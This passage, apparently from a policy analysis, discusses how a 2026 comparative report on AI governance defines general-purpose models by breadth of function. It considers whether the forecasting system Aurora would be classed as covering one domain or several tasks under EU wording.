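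*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national policies, draws a similar line. It defines general-purpose models partly by the range of things they can do, in contrast to models "specialized for one specific function or domain". This working definition is not law, but the word "domain" would affect how Aurora is classified. Aurora's four kinds of forecasting might count as several distinct tasks under the EU's wording, but they would more easily count as a single domain.
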